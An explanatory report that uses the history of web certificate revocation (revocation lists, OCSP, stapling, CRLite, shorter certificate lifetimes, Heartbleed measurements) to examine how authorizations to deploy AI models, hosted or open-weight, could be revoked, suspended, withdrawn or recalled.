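# Revoking authorizations to deploy AI models: lessons from web certificates

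## Certificates, AI releases and what revocation means

Revocation means ending a permission before it expires. Here, the permission is an authorization to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) model, given by a body entitled to allow a specified model to be put into use under stated conditions. Such arrangements are still being developed, but the need to end a deployment early has already arisen. In June 2026, a US government order took two models from the company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for eighteen days.

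The web has much longer experience with revocation. Websites have used certificates to prove their identity since the mid-1990s, and the outside organizations that issue these certificates can revoke them. Revocation often failed because browsers did not check whether a certificate was still good, or went ahead when the check got no answer. Browser makers later began to refuse certificates that lacked proof of entry in a public log, and this reform worked much better. How far these experiences apply to AI depends on how closely an authorization to deploy a model resembles a web certificate.

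### A visit to a bank's website

A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. When a customer visits a bank's website, the certificate guards against someone on the network impersonating the bank. It also helps set up the encryption that keeps others from reading the traffic.

Before the visit, the bank generates two matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it hands out. Anyone with the public key can verify a signature made with the private key, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The bank then applies to a certificate authority (CA), an organization that browser makers trust to issue certificates, and the CA must check that the applicant controls the bank's domain name.

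Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes how the largest CA issues a certificate. The CA sets a challenge, such as placing a file at a particular path on the site, and the applicant's software completes it. The CA then checks the result from several points on the network, because the check has to run over an unencrypted connection and an attacker might tamper with it at any single point. After the applicant passes, its software sends a request containing the public key. The CA verifies the signatures on the request, signs a certificate that ties the key to the site's domain name, and submits the certificate to public logs.

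Checking control of a domain name now takes less than a minute, according to Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, a short history by a cybersecurity executive. The check can be that quick because a basic certificate shows only that its holder controls the name, not that a bank using the name is honest or solvent.

When the customer connects, the bank's server presents the certificate, and the browser checks whether it can trust the signature. It relies on a root program, which consists of a browser or operating-system maker's rules for CAs and its list of the CAs it trusts. The CA that signed the bank's certificate usually holds a certificate signed by another CA, so the browser follows the chain of signatures upward, looking for a CA on the list. If it finds one, the name on the certificate matches the site's, and the dates are current, the connection opens.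 If it doesn't find one, Chrome users can see a warning or an error page, according to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8*.

The browser is the relying party in this arrangement, meaning that it acts on an authorization and can refuse when the authorization is missing or revoked. (The formal rules reserve the term for the person or company using the browser, but the software does the refusing.) This ability to refuse gives browser makers their power over CAs. The issuing rules, the *Latest Baseline Requirements*, come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, and bind no CA until browser makers adopt and enforce them. Google, for example, can remove a CA that breaks the rules from Chrome's list of trusted CAs, or limit which of that CA's certificates Chrome accepts.

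### Why a certificate may have to end early

Every certificate has a start date and an end date, but it can become unsafe to trust before it expires. A thief who copies the bank's private key can use it with the certificate to impersonate the bank. Sometimes the CA is at fault. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and obtained hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Zeltser writes that they used one to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. The problem can also arise without any wrongdoing, when a domain changes hands and the former owner still has a working key and certificate for it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists a revocation reason for holders who no longer own all the names in their certificate.

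According to DigiCert, itself a CA, the Forum's rules then give the CA 24 hours to revoke the certificate if the site's owner asks, if the certificate was issued without proper authorization, or if someone has stolen or compromised the key. On other grounds, the CA has up to five days.

Revoking a certificate is difficult because the bank's server has its own copy, which the CA cannot alter, and goes on presenting it. The CA can only publish a notice that the certificate has been revoked. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes the standard method, in which the CA adds the certificate's serial number to a certificate revocation list, a signed file that anyone can fetch. One list that Let's Encrypt published in April 2026 held 1,562 serial numbers. The certificate itself does not change, so a browser cannot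 tell that it has been revoked unless it checks the list or learns of the revocation some other way.

This design would make revocation easy to undo, since deleting the entry would make the certificate valid again. The CA/Browser Forum forbids CAs from deleting the entry until after the certificate expires, and from listing a certificate as suspended. A website that deserves trust again gets a new certificate with a new serial number.

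### One AI release

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. The weights are a file, but a developer usually releases more than the file. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new set of weights in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes both.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are automatic filters that trigger on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity filter triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable 5's place. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted partners, beginning with organizations that defend critical software. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scores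 far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8. By June 11, Anthropic had already changed the behavior of the safeguard that limits help with building other frontier models.

A model may run on its developer's own service or on a cloud platform, where it matters who operates the platform. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes the platforms that Anthropic operates, some of them on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, from two that its partners operate, Amazon Bedrock and a Google-managed service. On all of these platforms the model is hosted, meaning that users send requests over a network and the operator keeps the weights. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, copy and run them on their own machines, with or without the developer's recommended safeguards.

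An operator can switch off a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page but can't disable the copies people already have. EU lawmakers recognized this difference in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which among other things prohibits certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Its preamble suggests that providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could follow up on misuse and report it. The preamble also says that the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example.

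### Ending a deployment

Revocation ends an authorization early, and suspension is a temporary revocation. The web's rules don't allow certificates to be suspended, but the US order of June 2026 in effect suspended Anthropic's two models.

Withdrawal and recall apply to the product, while revocation applies to the permission. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use of" a system that deployers already have. For a hosted model, the two have nearly the same effect, since shutting down the servers cuts off both new and existing users. For an open-weight model, taking down the download page is a withdrawal, but a recall would have to reach every copy.

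The definitions have some weaknesses. Both classify a measure by its aim, so a measure intended to disable copies of a system can count as a recall even if it disables none. Both refer to AI systems, whereas the Act defines a general-purpose AI model separately, as something that others can build into systems. The term "deployer" excludes people who use a system for private, non-professional purposes, so it is unclear whether a recall extends to a hobbyist with a copy at home. The definitions also do not by themselves give any authority the power to order either measure.

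Retiring an old model looks much the same to users as revoking its authorization, but retirement is a business decision. No outside body has to order it, and nobody has to find the model dangerous. Anthropic retires models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It gave notice for Claude Opus 4.1 on June 5, 2026 and retired the model on August 5. Requests to it now fail. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models public again at some point.

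Even this routine procedure does not take effect for every user on the same day. Anthropic sets the dates only for the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own, so a model removed from one platform may still be available on another.

### The two permissions compared

The table sets the parts of the web's system beside their nearest AI counterparts. "Unsettled" marks a cell where AI has no agreed equivalent.

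| Part | Web certificate | Authorization to deploy an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A CA on the browser's list | Unsettled: perhaps a regulator or an accredited assessor |
| Holder | The website's operator | The company that supplies a hosted model; unsettled for downloaded copies |
| Relying party | The browser | Unsettled: perhaps a cloud platform, a business customer or a chip |
| Thing authorized | Use of one key for the named domains | Unsettled: the weights alone, or the weights with their safeguards, users and purpose |
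| Status channel | Revocation lists and online queries to the CA | Unsettled: no common list or query |
| Public record | Public logs of certificates | Unsettled: developers publish reports, but there is no agreed log |

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that AI has no formal authorization at all, nothing like an aircraft's airworthiness certificate to settle whether a given system may operate in a given place for a given purpose. Saparning proposes a signed certificate with an expiry date and a revocation status, which hospitals, insurers and regulators could query by machine.

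The diagnosis is probably a little too sweeping, since EU law already has the CE marking, which a provider uses to indicate that its AI system meets the legal requirements. But the provider makes that statement itself, so the issuer and the holder are the same company, even where an outside body has assessed the system first. A marking also works poorly for revocation, because it gives a customer's computer nothing to query. Saparning's paper is a design, so it shows what could fill the empty cells but not whether anyone would honor the result.

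One difference would remain even if somebody filled every cell in the table. A CA verifies control of a domain name, which software can test in seconds. The issuer of an AI authorization would have to judge whether a model is safe enough for some use, and competent people could disagree about that and, later, about whether to revoke the authorization.

For both web certificates and AI authorizations, a revocation is a message that has no effect until somebody acts on it. Nothing changes on a bank's server when its certificate's serial number is published, or in a data center when an order is signed. The questions for each system are then who receives the message, who must act on it, and who can tell whether they did.

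On the web, anyone can find out that a certificate has been revoked, because CAs must publish their revocation lists at public addresses. The duty to act on a revocation is much weaker. The CA/Browser Forum sets detailed obligations for CAs but none for relying parties, beyond a note that they should check whether a certificate is still good. Compliance is at least easy to test, since anyone can open a site with a revoked certificate and see how the browser responds.

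A revocation notice for a hosted model has to reach only the few companies that operate it, and each of them can cut off its own users. Customers notice when their requests fail, but a failed request shows only that one means of access has been cut off, and the company may still run the model internally. For an open-weight model, nobody has a full list of the people who hold a copy, so the issuer does not know whom to notify, and a copy on a private machine can keep running unseen by outsiders.

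## Why revoked web certificates kept working

Engineers tried several ways to send a CA's revocation notices to browsers, each fixing a fault in the one before. But until recently, a thief with a stolen key could get around all of them.

### Downloading the list

In the oldest method, the browser checks whether a certificate has been revoked. The certificate contains the address of the CA's revocation list. The browser downloads the list, verifies the CA's signature, makes sure the list is current and looks for the certificate's serial number. It should open the connection only if the number is not on the list.

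The lists were too big to download just to check one certificate, because the user would have had to wait for the whole list. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 lists every day for six months. Half of the lists were under 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes, the list for the average customer of the CA GoDaddy was over a megabyte, and the largest was 76 megabytes. The traffic was also expensive for CAs. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that one wave of revocations in 2014 added $400,000 to a single CA's monthly bandwidth bill.

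A browser can save some of this traffic by keeping a copy of the list, but the copy goes out of date. The Let's Encrypt list that APNIC examined in April 2026 was dated April 22, and its next update was due May 1. A browser holding that copy could keep trusting a revoked certificate for up to nine days without breaking any rule.

### Asking about one certificate

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the CA the certificate's serial number, and the CA returns a signed reply that gives the status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown" and the dates between which the reply is valid. The query and reply together are usually smaller than a kilobyte.

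The browser still has to wait for the answer before it can begin to load the page, and Mozilla's *CRLite* puts the typical delay at 100 milliseconds. The answer may also be out of date, because CAs prepare replies in advance and browsers store them. APNIC shows one reply that was valid for seven days, so a "good" reply signed an hour before a revocation could stay in use for almost seven days after it.

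OCSP also involved CAs in visits to websites. Previously, a CA dealt with a website once, when it issued the certificate. With OCSP, it had to answer quickly, at any hour, whenever a browser was opening a connection and had no stored reply. By early 2025, Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion of these requests a month.

Each time a browser asked a certificate authority (CA) whether a site's certificate had been revoked, the CA could see which site the person was visiting and from which internet address. Browsers generally sent these requests unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read them too. Let's Encrypt did not keep the information, but it pointed out that a government could legally compel a CA to collect it.

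### When no answer comes

Sometimes the CA's server is down, or the network drops the request. The browser can then fail open, which means proceeding as if the certificate were good, or fail closed, which means refusing to connect. The technical standard for certificates gives such a certificate the status "undetermined" but does not specify what a browser should do, and nearly all browsers failed open.

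Failing open is a serious weakness because an attacker can block the CA's answer deliberately. To use a bank's stolen key, a thief must get the victim's browser to connect to the thief's server instead of the bank's, usually by controlling part of the network between the browser and the bank, such as the wireless router in a café. From there the thief can also discard the browser's question to the CA. The browser gets no answer, so it fails open and accepts the revoked certificate. Adam Langley, a Google engineer whom APNIC quotes, called online checking "useless" because "it doesn't stop attacks".

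Suppose browsers check for revocation on a share *c* of connections, and would refuse to connect on a share *f* of those if they got no answer. If a thief using a revoked certificate blocks the checks, revocation protects only *c* × *f* of connections.

APNIC's *What's going on with certificate revocation?* (2022) measured *c*. Researchers directed about 16.5 million browsers to a site with a revoked certificate and used the server's logs to see which ones loaded the page. About 79% did, so *c* was about 21%. Nobody was blocking revocation checks in that test, so it gives no value for *f*. If one in ten checking browsers refused to load the page when it got no answer, the protection would be 0.21 × 0.10, or about 2%. If none refused, the protection would be zero, even if every browser checked.

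Langley's verdict is a little too strong, because some thieves cannot block the question. A thief who diverts the bank's traffic from far away, for instance by tampering with domain name records, may have no control over the victim's route to the CA. If *b* is the share of attacks in which the thief can block the question, the protection becomes *c* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *f*). With *c* at 21%, *f* at zero and *b* at 80%, the protection is about 4%.

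### Why browsers would not fail closed

Browser makers had the power to raise *f*, which looks like the obvious fix, but they were reluctant, in large part because users would blame them when a CA's server failed. If one browser refuses to open a bank's site because the CA's server is down, and a rival browser opens it, customers will conclude that the first browser is broken. Liu and colleagues describe the makers as unwilling to let their reputation for reliability depend on a scattered collection of CAs.

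The outages would also have been large. Suppose a CA's status service works 99.9% of the time. If browsers failed closed and had no stored replies, every site with a certificate from that CA would be unreachable for about 43 minutes a month. An attacker could take all of those sites offline at once by flooding the status server with traffic. Since most lost replies presumably come from ordinary faults, nearly all the sites that browsers refused to load would be honest ones.

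Liu and colleagues disagreed, arguing that CAs can spread copies of their replies over many servers, as other high-traffic services do, and that customers would soon put pressure on a CA whose outages took their sites down. This might have worked if all the browser makers had acted together. But the record of the status services is not encouraging. *SC-63*, a document that CAs and browser makers considered when they later voted on OCSP's future, mentions a high volume of routine incidents.

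A cloud platform that had to confirm an AI model's authorization before running it would face the same choice whenever the regulator's server did not respond. Browser makers were free to choose and mostly put availability first. A platform with paying customers would probably do the same unless the terms of the authorization specified in advance what it must do.

### Attaching the answer to the certificate

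With stapling, the bank's server asks the CA for the certificate's status, so the browser doesn't have to. The server does this periodically and attaches the latest reply to the certificate it presents. It cannot forge the reply, because the CA has signed it. The browser doesn't have to wait for the CA, and the CA no longer learns who is visiting the bank.

Stapling depended on website operators turning it on, and most did not. In a scan from March 2015, Liu and colleagues found that about 5% of certificates were on at least one server that stapled. They estimated the true figure at 6% or 7%, because some server software, including the popular Nginx, sends no staple until it has fetched one, so a single visit can miss servers that support stapling. *Certificate revocation*, by the internet security company Netcraft, reports a higher figure of 24% from its own survey. The two figures are hard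 to reconcile, but both mean that most certificates were served without a staple.

Wider use of stapling would not have stopped the thief, who runs a separate server and can leave the staple off. The browser can't distinguish the thief's server from that of a bank that never enabled stapling, so it falls back on a live query to check whether the certificate has been revoked, and the thief blocks that query.

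Must-staple closes that gap with a flag in the certificate that requires the browser to refuse the connection unless a valid staple comes with it. The thief cannot remove the flag without invalidating the CA's signature. By using the flag, the bank asks browsers to fail closed for its site alone and accepts the risk of outages. Revocation can still take effect late, because the thief can collect a "good" reply beforehand and keep attaching it until it expires.

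Few operators asked for the flag. Visitors whose browsers honored it would be locked out if the CA's status server stayed down for longer than the last reply was valid, or if the bank's server restarted and had not yet fetched a new reply. Let's Encrypt reported that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested must-staple. It stopped issuing certificates with the flag in May 2025.

### Heartbleed

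All of these methods depend on somebody requesting the revocation. In April 2014, a software bug gave the operators of a large part of the web a reason to request one at the same time.

The bug, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL, a software library that many web servers use for encryption. A browser could send the server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include the private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these messages, so operators could not tell whether anyone had stolen their keys. The safe response was to fix the software, get a new certificate for a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

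Heartbleed was publicly announced on April 7, 2014, which gave every affected site the same starting date for its response. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used this as a natural experiment in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. They used roughly weekly scans of the internet, beginning five months before the announcement, and selected the certificates of the million most popular sites. Many servers had already been repaired by the time of their own scan, three weeks after the announcement, so they identified formerly vulnerable servers by an unusual combination of features that in practice only the relevant line of OpenSSL versions had. This test identified 98% of the servers already known to have been vulnerable.

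Researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys Heartbleed could have exposed. By April 30, 2014, site operators had replaced 26.7% of them and revoked less than 13%.

The gap between those two figures is odd, because an operator who replaces a certificate for fear that its key was stolen has good reason to revoke the old one. Among the replacements that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed, 60% of the old certificates were not revoked during the study. About 4% of the new certificates used the same key as the old ones, so replacing them gave no protection against a stolen key.

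Those who did act mostly acted early. Revocations among the popular sites rose from an average of 29 a day to 1,414, although Cloudflare alone accounted for more than 19,000 of the total. On the web as a whole, Netcraft counted over 80,000 revocations by April 15. The rate dropped each weekend, and by April 28 the number of sites revoking was close to its old level. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of exposed certificates still unrevoked after *x* days:

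0.830 + 0.179 × e^(−0.073*x*)

The second term halves about every nine and a half days, so the curve flattens out at 83%. Three weeks of data are not enough to establish what happened over the following years, but if that trend had continued, five in six exposed certificates would never have been revoked. Some of them were not due to expire until 2020.

The delay came from people, either site operators who did not request revocation or CA staff who were slow to process requests. The CAs' publishing systems added little delay. When Zhang and colleagues downloaded the revocation lists, 95% were less than a day old, so an operator's request could have taken effect on the list within about a day.

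### Which browsers checked

The study by Liu and colleagues, published the next year, traced revocation from the website to the browser. They collected about five million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the internet and checked their status each day. Just over 8% of the unexpired certificates had been revoked, up from a little over 1% before Heartbleed, which caused most of the revocations. Of the certificates that servers were still presenting to visitors, under 1% had been revoked. Each site presenting a revoked certificate had left it in service on at least one machine after revoking it.

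The researchers built 244 tests for the browsers. They created their own CA, set each browser to trust it, and issued certificates with every combination of features they wanted to examine. They revoked the website's certificate in some tests and a CA's certificate further up the chain in others. They also made the status information unavailable in four ways, for example by having the CA's server not respond. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table gives the main results for an ordinary website's certificate.

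| Browser | Did it check? | If no status was available |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | No | Connected |
| Firefox 40 | Yes, by OCSP only | Connected |
| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | Connected in most cases |
| Opera 31 | Yes | Connected in most cases |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Yes | Warned the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Refused |
| Tested browsers on iPhone, Android and Windows Phone | No | Connected |

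Chrome did check "extended validation" certificates, for which the CA looks into the applicant's identity more thoroughly. The phone browsers did not check whether any certificate had been revoked. On Android, Chrome and the built-in browser asked servers for a staple but ignored it, connecting even when it showed that the certificate had been revoked. Checking the staple would have needed no extra connection, so saving mobile data cannot explain why they ignored it.

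Liu and colleagues describe a standoff between the two sides. Site operators could say that revoking was pointless because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers could say that checking was pointless because operators rarely revoked. The losses also multiply. If operators revoke 13% of the dangerous certificates and 21% of browsers check, revocation protects visitors in fewer than 3% of cases, even when no thief is blocking anything. (The two figures come from different years, so this is only a rough guide.)

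### Sending the list in advance

By then, Google had stopped having Chrome ask CAs about revocation at connection time. Instead, Google's servers collect the CAs' revocation lists and send a selection of the entries, called a CRLSet, to every copy of Chrome as a routine update. Chrome checks each certificate against its stored CRLSet, so an attacker on the network gains nothing by blocking requests to the CA, and no CA learns about the visit.

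Google limited the file to 250 kilobytes, so it left out most revoked certificates. Liu and colleagues counted about 11.5 million revoked certificates on the CAs' lists and found only 41,105 of them, about 0.35%, in any CRLSet. Hardly anyone would ever encounter many of those certificates, so a count of well-known sites is perhaps fairer to Google. Coverage was still poor for the thousand most popular sites, where the CRLSets contained 41 of 392 revoked certificates. Google usually added the entries it selected within a day or two, but it often removed them early, at a median of 187 days before the certificate expired.

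A short list could be enough if it held the most important revocations. In 2024 Chrome began to cover certificates that CAs had marked as revoked because of a compromised key. In a message Schanck quotes, a Chrome developer promised that Chrome would block them within 24 to 48 hours. One CRLSet from that October held 28,669 entries in 540 kilobytes. Schanck's survey that day found 28,575 revocations for compromised keys, about 0.3% of all the revocations it counted.

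This approach relies on CAs and site operators giving the true reason for each revocation. Mozilla objects that about half of all revocations come with no reason and that the reasons given are often ambiguous. The Heartbleed data support this objection, since nearly everyone who revoked a certificate because of that bug feared their key had been stolen, yet only 1.2% of the entries gave a compromised key as the reason. A list that included only entries with that reason would have missed almost all of these revocations.

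### Fitting every revocation into a few megabytes

Mozilla's system, CRLite, also sends the information in advance, but it aims to include every revocation. Academic researchers proposed it in 2017. Mozilla collects existing certificates from the public certificate logs and checks the CAs' lists to see which are revoked. With both sources, it can safely compress the data heavily, because it can test the compressed file against every certificate it knows of and correct the mistakes before sending the file out.

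The compression has two stages. The first is a filter that lets through every revoked certificate and, by chance, a small share of the good ones. Mozilla runs all the good certificates through the filter to find the ones that pass. It then builds a table that records whether each certificate that passed is good or revoked, using about one bit for each. Firefox treats a certificate as revoked only if it passes the filter and the table marks it as revoked.

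On October 31, 2024, for example, Mozilla knew of 903 million unexpired certificates, of which 8.7 million were revoked. A filter that uses six bits for each revoked certificate lets through one in 64 (2⁶) good certificates, or about 14 million. The second table then separates these from the 8.7 million revoked certificates, using one bit for each certificate in either group. The total is 8.7 million × 6 + 22.7 million, or roughly 75 million bits, a little over 9 megabytes.

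That is already close to a theoretical limit. Recording which *r* of *n* items are revoked takes at least about *n* × H(*r*/*n*) bits if every selection is equally likely, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For Mozilla's figures, this limit is about 8.8 megabytes, but Schanck's encoding, the Clubcard, needed only 7.0.

The Clubcard gets below the limit by encoding each CA's certificates separately, which saves space because some CAs revoke a far larger share of their certificates than others. Suppose one CA has revoked 2% of its million certificates and another has revoked none of its million. Encoding them together takes at least 2,000,000 × H(0.01), or about 162,000 bits. Encoding them separately takes 1,000,000 × H(0.02), or about 141,000 bits, because the Clubcard only has to record that the second CA has no revocations.

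Mozilla needed this saving to be able to use CRLite. By mid-2024 the older encoding took about 18 megabytes for a full copy and 800 kilobytes a day for updates, and Mozilla had never turned it on for all users. With Clubcards, Firefox downloads a full copy of about 4 megabytes every 45 days and small updates in between, an average of 300 kilobytes a day. The CAs' own lists, about 3,000 in all, total 300 megabytes. Connections also became faster because Firefox no longer had to wait for OCSP replies.

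Mozilla sends updates every 12 hours, and that interval adds to the exposure window, the time between when a certificate should stop working and when it does. Shorter intervals use more data. Schanck estimates that six-hour updates would take 493 kilobytes per user per day, 12-hour updates 279, and 48-hour updates 150. The estimate also assumes that full copies are sent less often as the interval grows. An AI regulator would not face this tradeoff, because a list of every model whose authorization had ended would be short enough to send out in full within seconds.

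In tests with Nightly, the experimental version of Firefox, CRLite handled 93% of checks. In another 5%, the certificate was missing from CRLite's data. Schanck believes that most of these certificates had been issued in roughly the past day and that the logs had not yet fully taken them in. This gap matters because certificates are most likely to be revoked soon after they are issued.

A mass revocation would also make the file much larger. Schanck considers a CA with 180 million certificates that has to revoke the 14 million it issued in one week. That CA's share of the Clubcard would grow from 0.3 megabytes to 10.6. Grouping certificates by expiry date as well as by CA would keep the growth much smaller, and Mozilla is working on better groupings.

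### The end of live queries

Few people defended OCSP once browsers could receive revocations in advance. In July 2023 the CA/Browser Forum voted to make it optional for CAs and to require revocation lists instead. The Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) records 28 CAs in favor and one against, with Google, Mozilla and Apple also in favor. *SC-63* gives the exposure of people's browsing history as a main reason for the change, along with the cost of running OCSP reliably for the whole web.

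The requirement to publish revocation lists mattered as much as the permission to drop OCSP. Some CAs, including Let's Encrypt until 2022, had published revocations only through OCSP. Mozilla's CRLite collects CAs' lists, so it couldn't include CAs that had none, and Schanck writes that reliance on OCSP alone severely limited its early version.

The proposal met some opposition before the vote. In *Discussion Period Begins*, a message to the Forum's mailing list, Thayer (2023) accepted that OCSP was unreliable but argued that the volume of requests suggested many programs still depended on it. This worry had some basis, since Google's CA put off removing OCSP until May 1, 2026 because customers had asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

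In May 2025, Let's Encrypt stopped putting the address of its OCSP service into new certificates. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so every certificate containing the address had expired by August. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) announced that the service was turned off on August 6. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in certificate revocation lists.

In 2026 a person's protection therefore depends largely on which browser they use. Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and scheduled live queries for basic certificates to end in Firefox 142. *Fast, private and secure (pick three)*, also from Mozilla, treats Firefox 142 as the start of full use. Desktop Firefox users now receive nearly all revocations within about half a day after Mozilla collects them. Mozilla has said only that it hopes to do the same in "more constrained" environments,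 which would include phones.

Chrome, the most widely used browser, still relies on a selected list of revocations called a CRLSet. Mozilla found that a recent CRLSet held about 35,000 of four million revocations, or about 1%. APNIC reported in April 2026 that Safari still made live queries, but it can't check Let's Encrypt certificates this way because Let's Encrypt no longer runs a service to answer them.

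Firefox refreshes its revocation data twice a day, so APNIC's article overstates Firefox's delay when it calls revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world". But a thief who needs a stolen key for only a few minutes can still finish well within the 12 hours between refreshes.

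## Authorizations that expire

Browsers enforce expiry dates far more reliably than revocations. The date is part of what the CA signs, so a thief cannot change it, and the browser only has to compare it with the computer's clock. If certificates last only a few days, a bad one soon stops working even in a browser that never learns of its revocation.

Blocking the network doesn't help the thief either. When CAs and browser makers discussed very short-lived certificates in 2014, one participant objected that website owners would have to contact their CA every day for a new one. Rowley (2014) of DigiCert replied in *Pre-Ballot* that if someone blocks that contact, "the cert is considered revoked". A certificate that can't be renewed therefore stops working, whereas most browsers still accepted a certificate when a status check got no answer.

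### Shrinking lifetimes

In 2012 a certificate could last 60 months. By 2020 the limit was 398 days, which *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) explains as a leap year, plus a 31-day month for renewal, plus one spare day. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the limit much further, with 25 CAs and four browser makers in favor, none against, and five CAs abstaining (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). According to DigiCert, the maximum fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days on March 15, 2027 and 47 days on March 15, 2029.

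The last figure is 47 days because the drafters had 45-day certificates in mind. Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, explained that the two extra days let CAs issue 45-day certificates without coming too close to the limit. Many owners renew after two-thirds of a certificate's life, which is a convenient 30 days for a 45-day certificate.

Let's Encrypt is ahead of this schedule. Most of its certificates last 90 days, and it plans to cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Since January 2026 it has offered all its subscribers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin (2026) writes in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that a main reason for offering them is that revocation is unreliable. Site owners have to ask for these certificates, and Let's Encrypt has no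 plan to make them the default.

CAs do not have to revoke certificates that last only a few days. In the 2023 ballot that made OCSP optional, the CA/Browser Forum exempted certificates lasting up to ten days, with the limit falling to seven days for those issued from March 15, 2026. It chose ten days because that was the longest a status reply could remain valid. A thief with a stapled "good" reply could already keep using a revoked certificate for that long, so a ten-day certificate that could not be revoked was no more dangerous.

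### Why automation came first

An administrator can renew a one-year certificate by hand. If owners renew after two-thirds of the lifetime, a 45-day certificate needs about 12 renewals a year per site, and a 160-hour certificate needs about 80. When Let's Encrypt launched in 2015, few tools could renew certificates automatically. It chose lifetimes of 90 days to push owners toward automation while still letting them renew by hand. ACME, the protocol behind most of these tools, became a formal standard in 2019.

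Revocation had always needed the same automation. The rules have set a 24-hour deadline for urgent revocations from the start, which makes sense only if owners can install a replacement that quickly. The 2025 ballot's drafters acknowledged that many could not. An owner who has automated renewal to meet a 47-day limit should also find emergency replacements much easier.

Some CAs thought the schedule was too fast. TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained, objected to the cut from 100 days to 47 and warned that sites unable to automate might give up encryption.

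Short lifetimes also make sites depend more on their CA, though far less than failing closed on OCSP would have. An owner who renews after two-thirds of the lifetime has 15 days to spare with a 45-day certificate and about 53 hours with a 160-hour one, so a CA's server can be down for a day without taking a site that renews on this schedule offline. Feisty Duck, a technical publisher, points out that too few companies have tried very short lifetimes to know whether they will cause more outages in practice.

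### How long a bad certificate keeps working

The exposure window closes when the certificate expires or when revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. If *R* is the lifetime remaining when something goes wrong, then

exposure window = min(*R*, *t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(distribute) + *t*(enforce))

The four times are how long people take to notice the problem, how long the CA takes to revoke the certificate, how long news of the revocation takes to reach browsers, and how long browsers take to act on it. For a browser that never checks, the last time is infinite and only *R* counts.

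Suppose a bank needs 14 days to notice that someone has stolen its key. The CA then takes the full day that the rules allow to revoke the certificate, and Firefox receives the revocation half a day later and enforces it at once. The total delay, *T*, is 15.5 days. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the certificate's lifetime of *L* days, the average remaining lifetime is *L*/2. With working revocation, the average window is *T* − *T*²/(2*L*) when *T* is shorter than *L*, and *L*/2 otherwise.

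| Lifetime (days) | Longest window, expiry only | Average window, expiry only | Average window, with revocation in 15.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 398 | 199 | 15.2 |
| 47 | 47 | 23.5 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Cutting certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 shortens the average window by almost six months in a browser that ignores revocation, and by about two days in Firefox. A six-day certificate leaves a shorter window than a 47-day one in either browser because it expires before the bank notices anything.

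The averages assume that failures occur at random points in a certificate's life, but key compromises tend to come early. Ma and colleagues examined about 286,000 certificates that CAs had revoked for a compromised key. Only 1% of the compromises came more than 90 days after the certificate was issued, and the median certificate had its full 398-day lifetime left to run. For stolen keys, the full lifetime is therefore a better estimate of the window than half of it. One large breach at the hosting company GoDaddy may strongly affect these figures, however. Domain sales come later, with 56% occurring more than 90 days after issue.

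The same researchers calculated the effect of shorter limits on certificate lifetimes. A 45-day maximum would have removed about 90% of the days during which a compromised key still had a valid certificate, and 97% of the days during which a domain's former owner still held one. A 215-day maximum, close to the current one, would have removed 44% and 36%, respectively.

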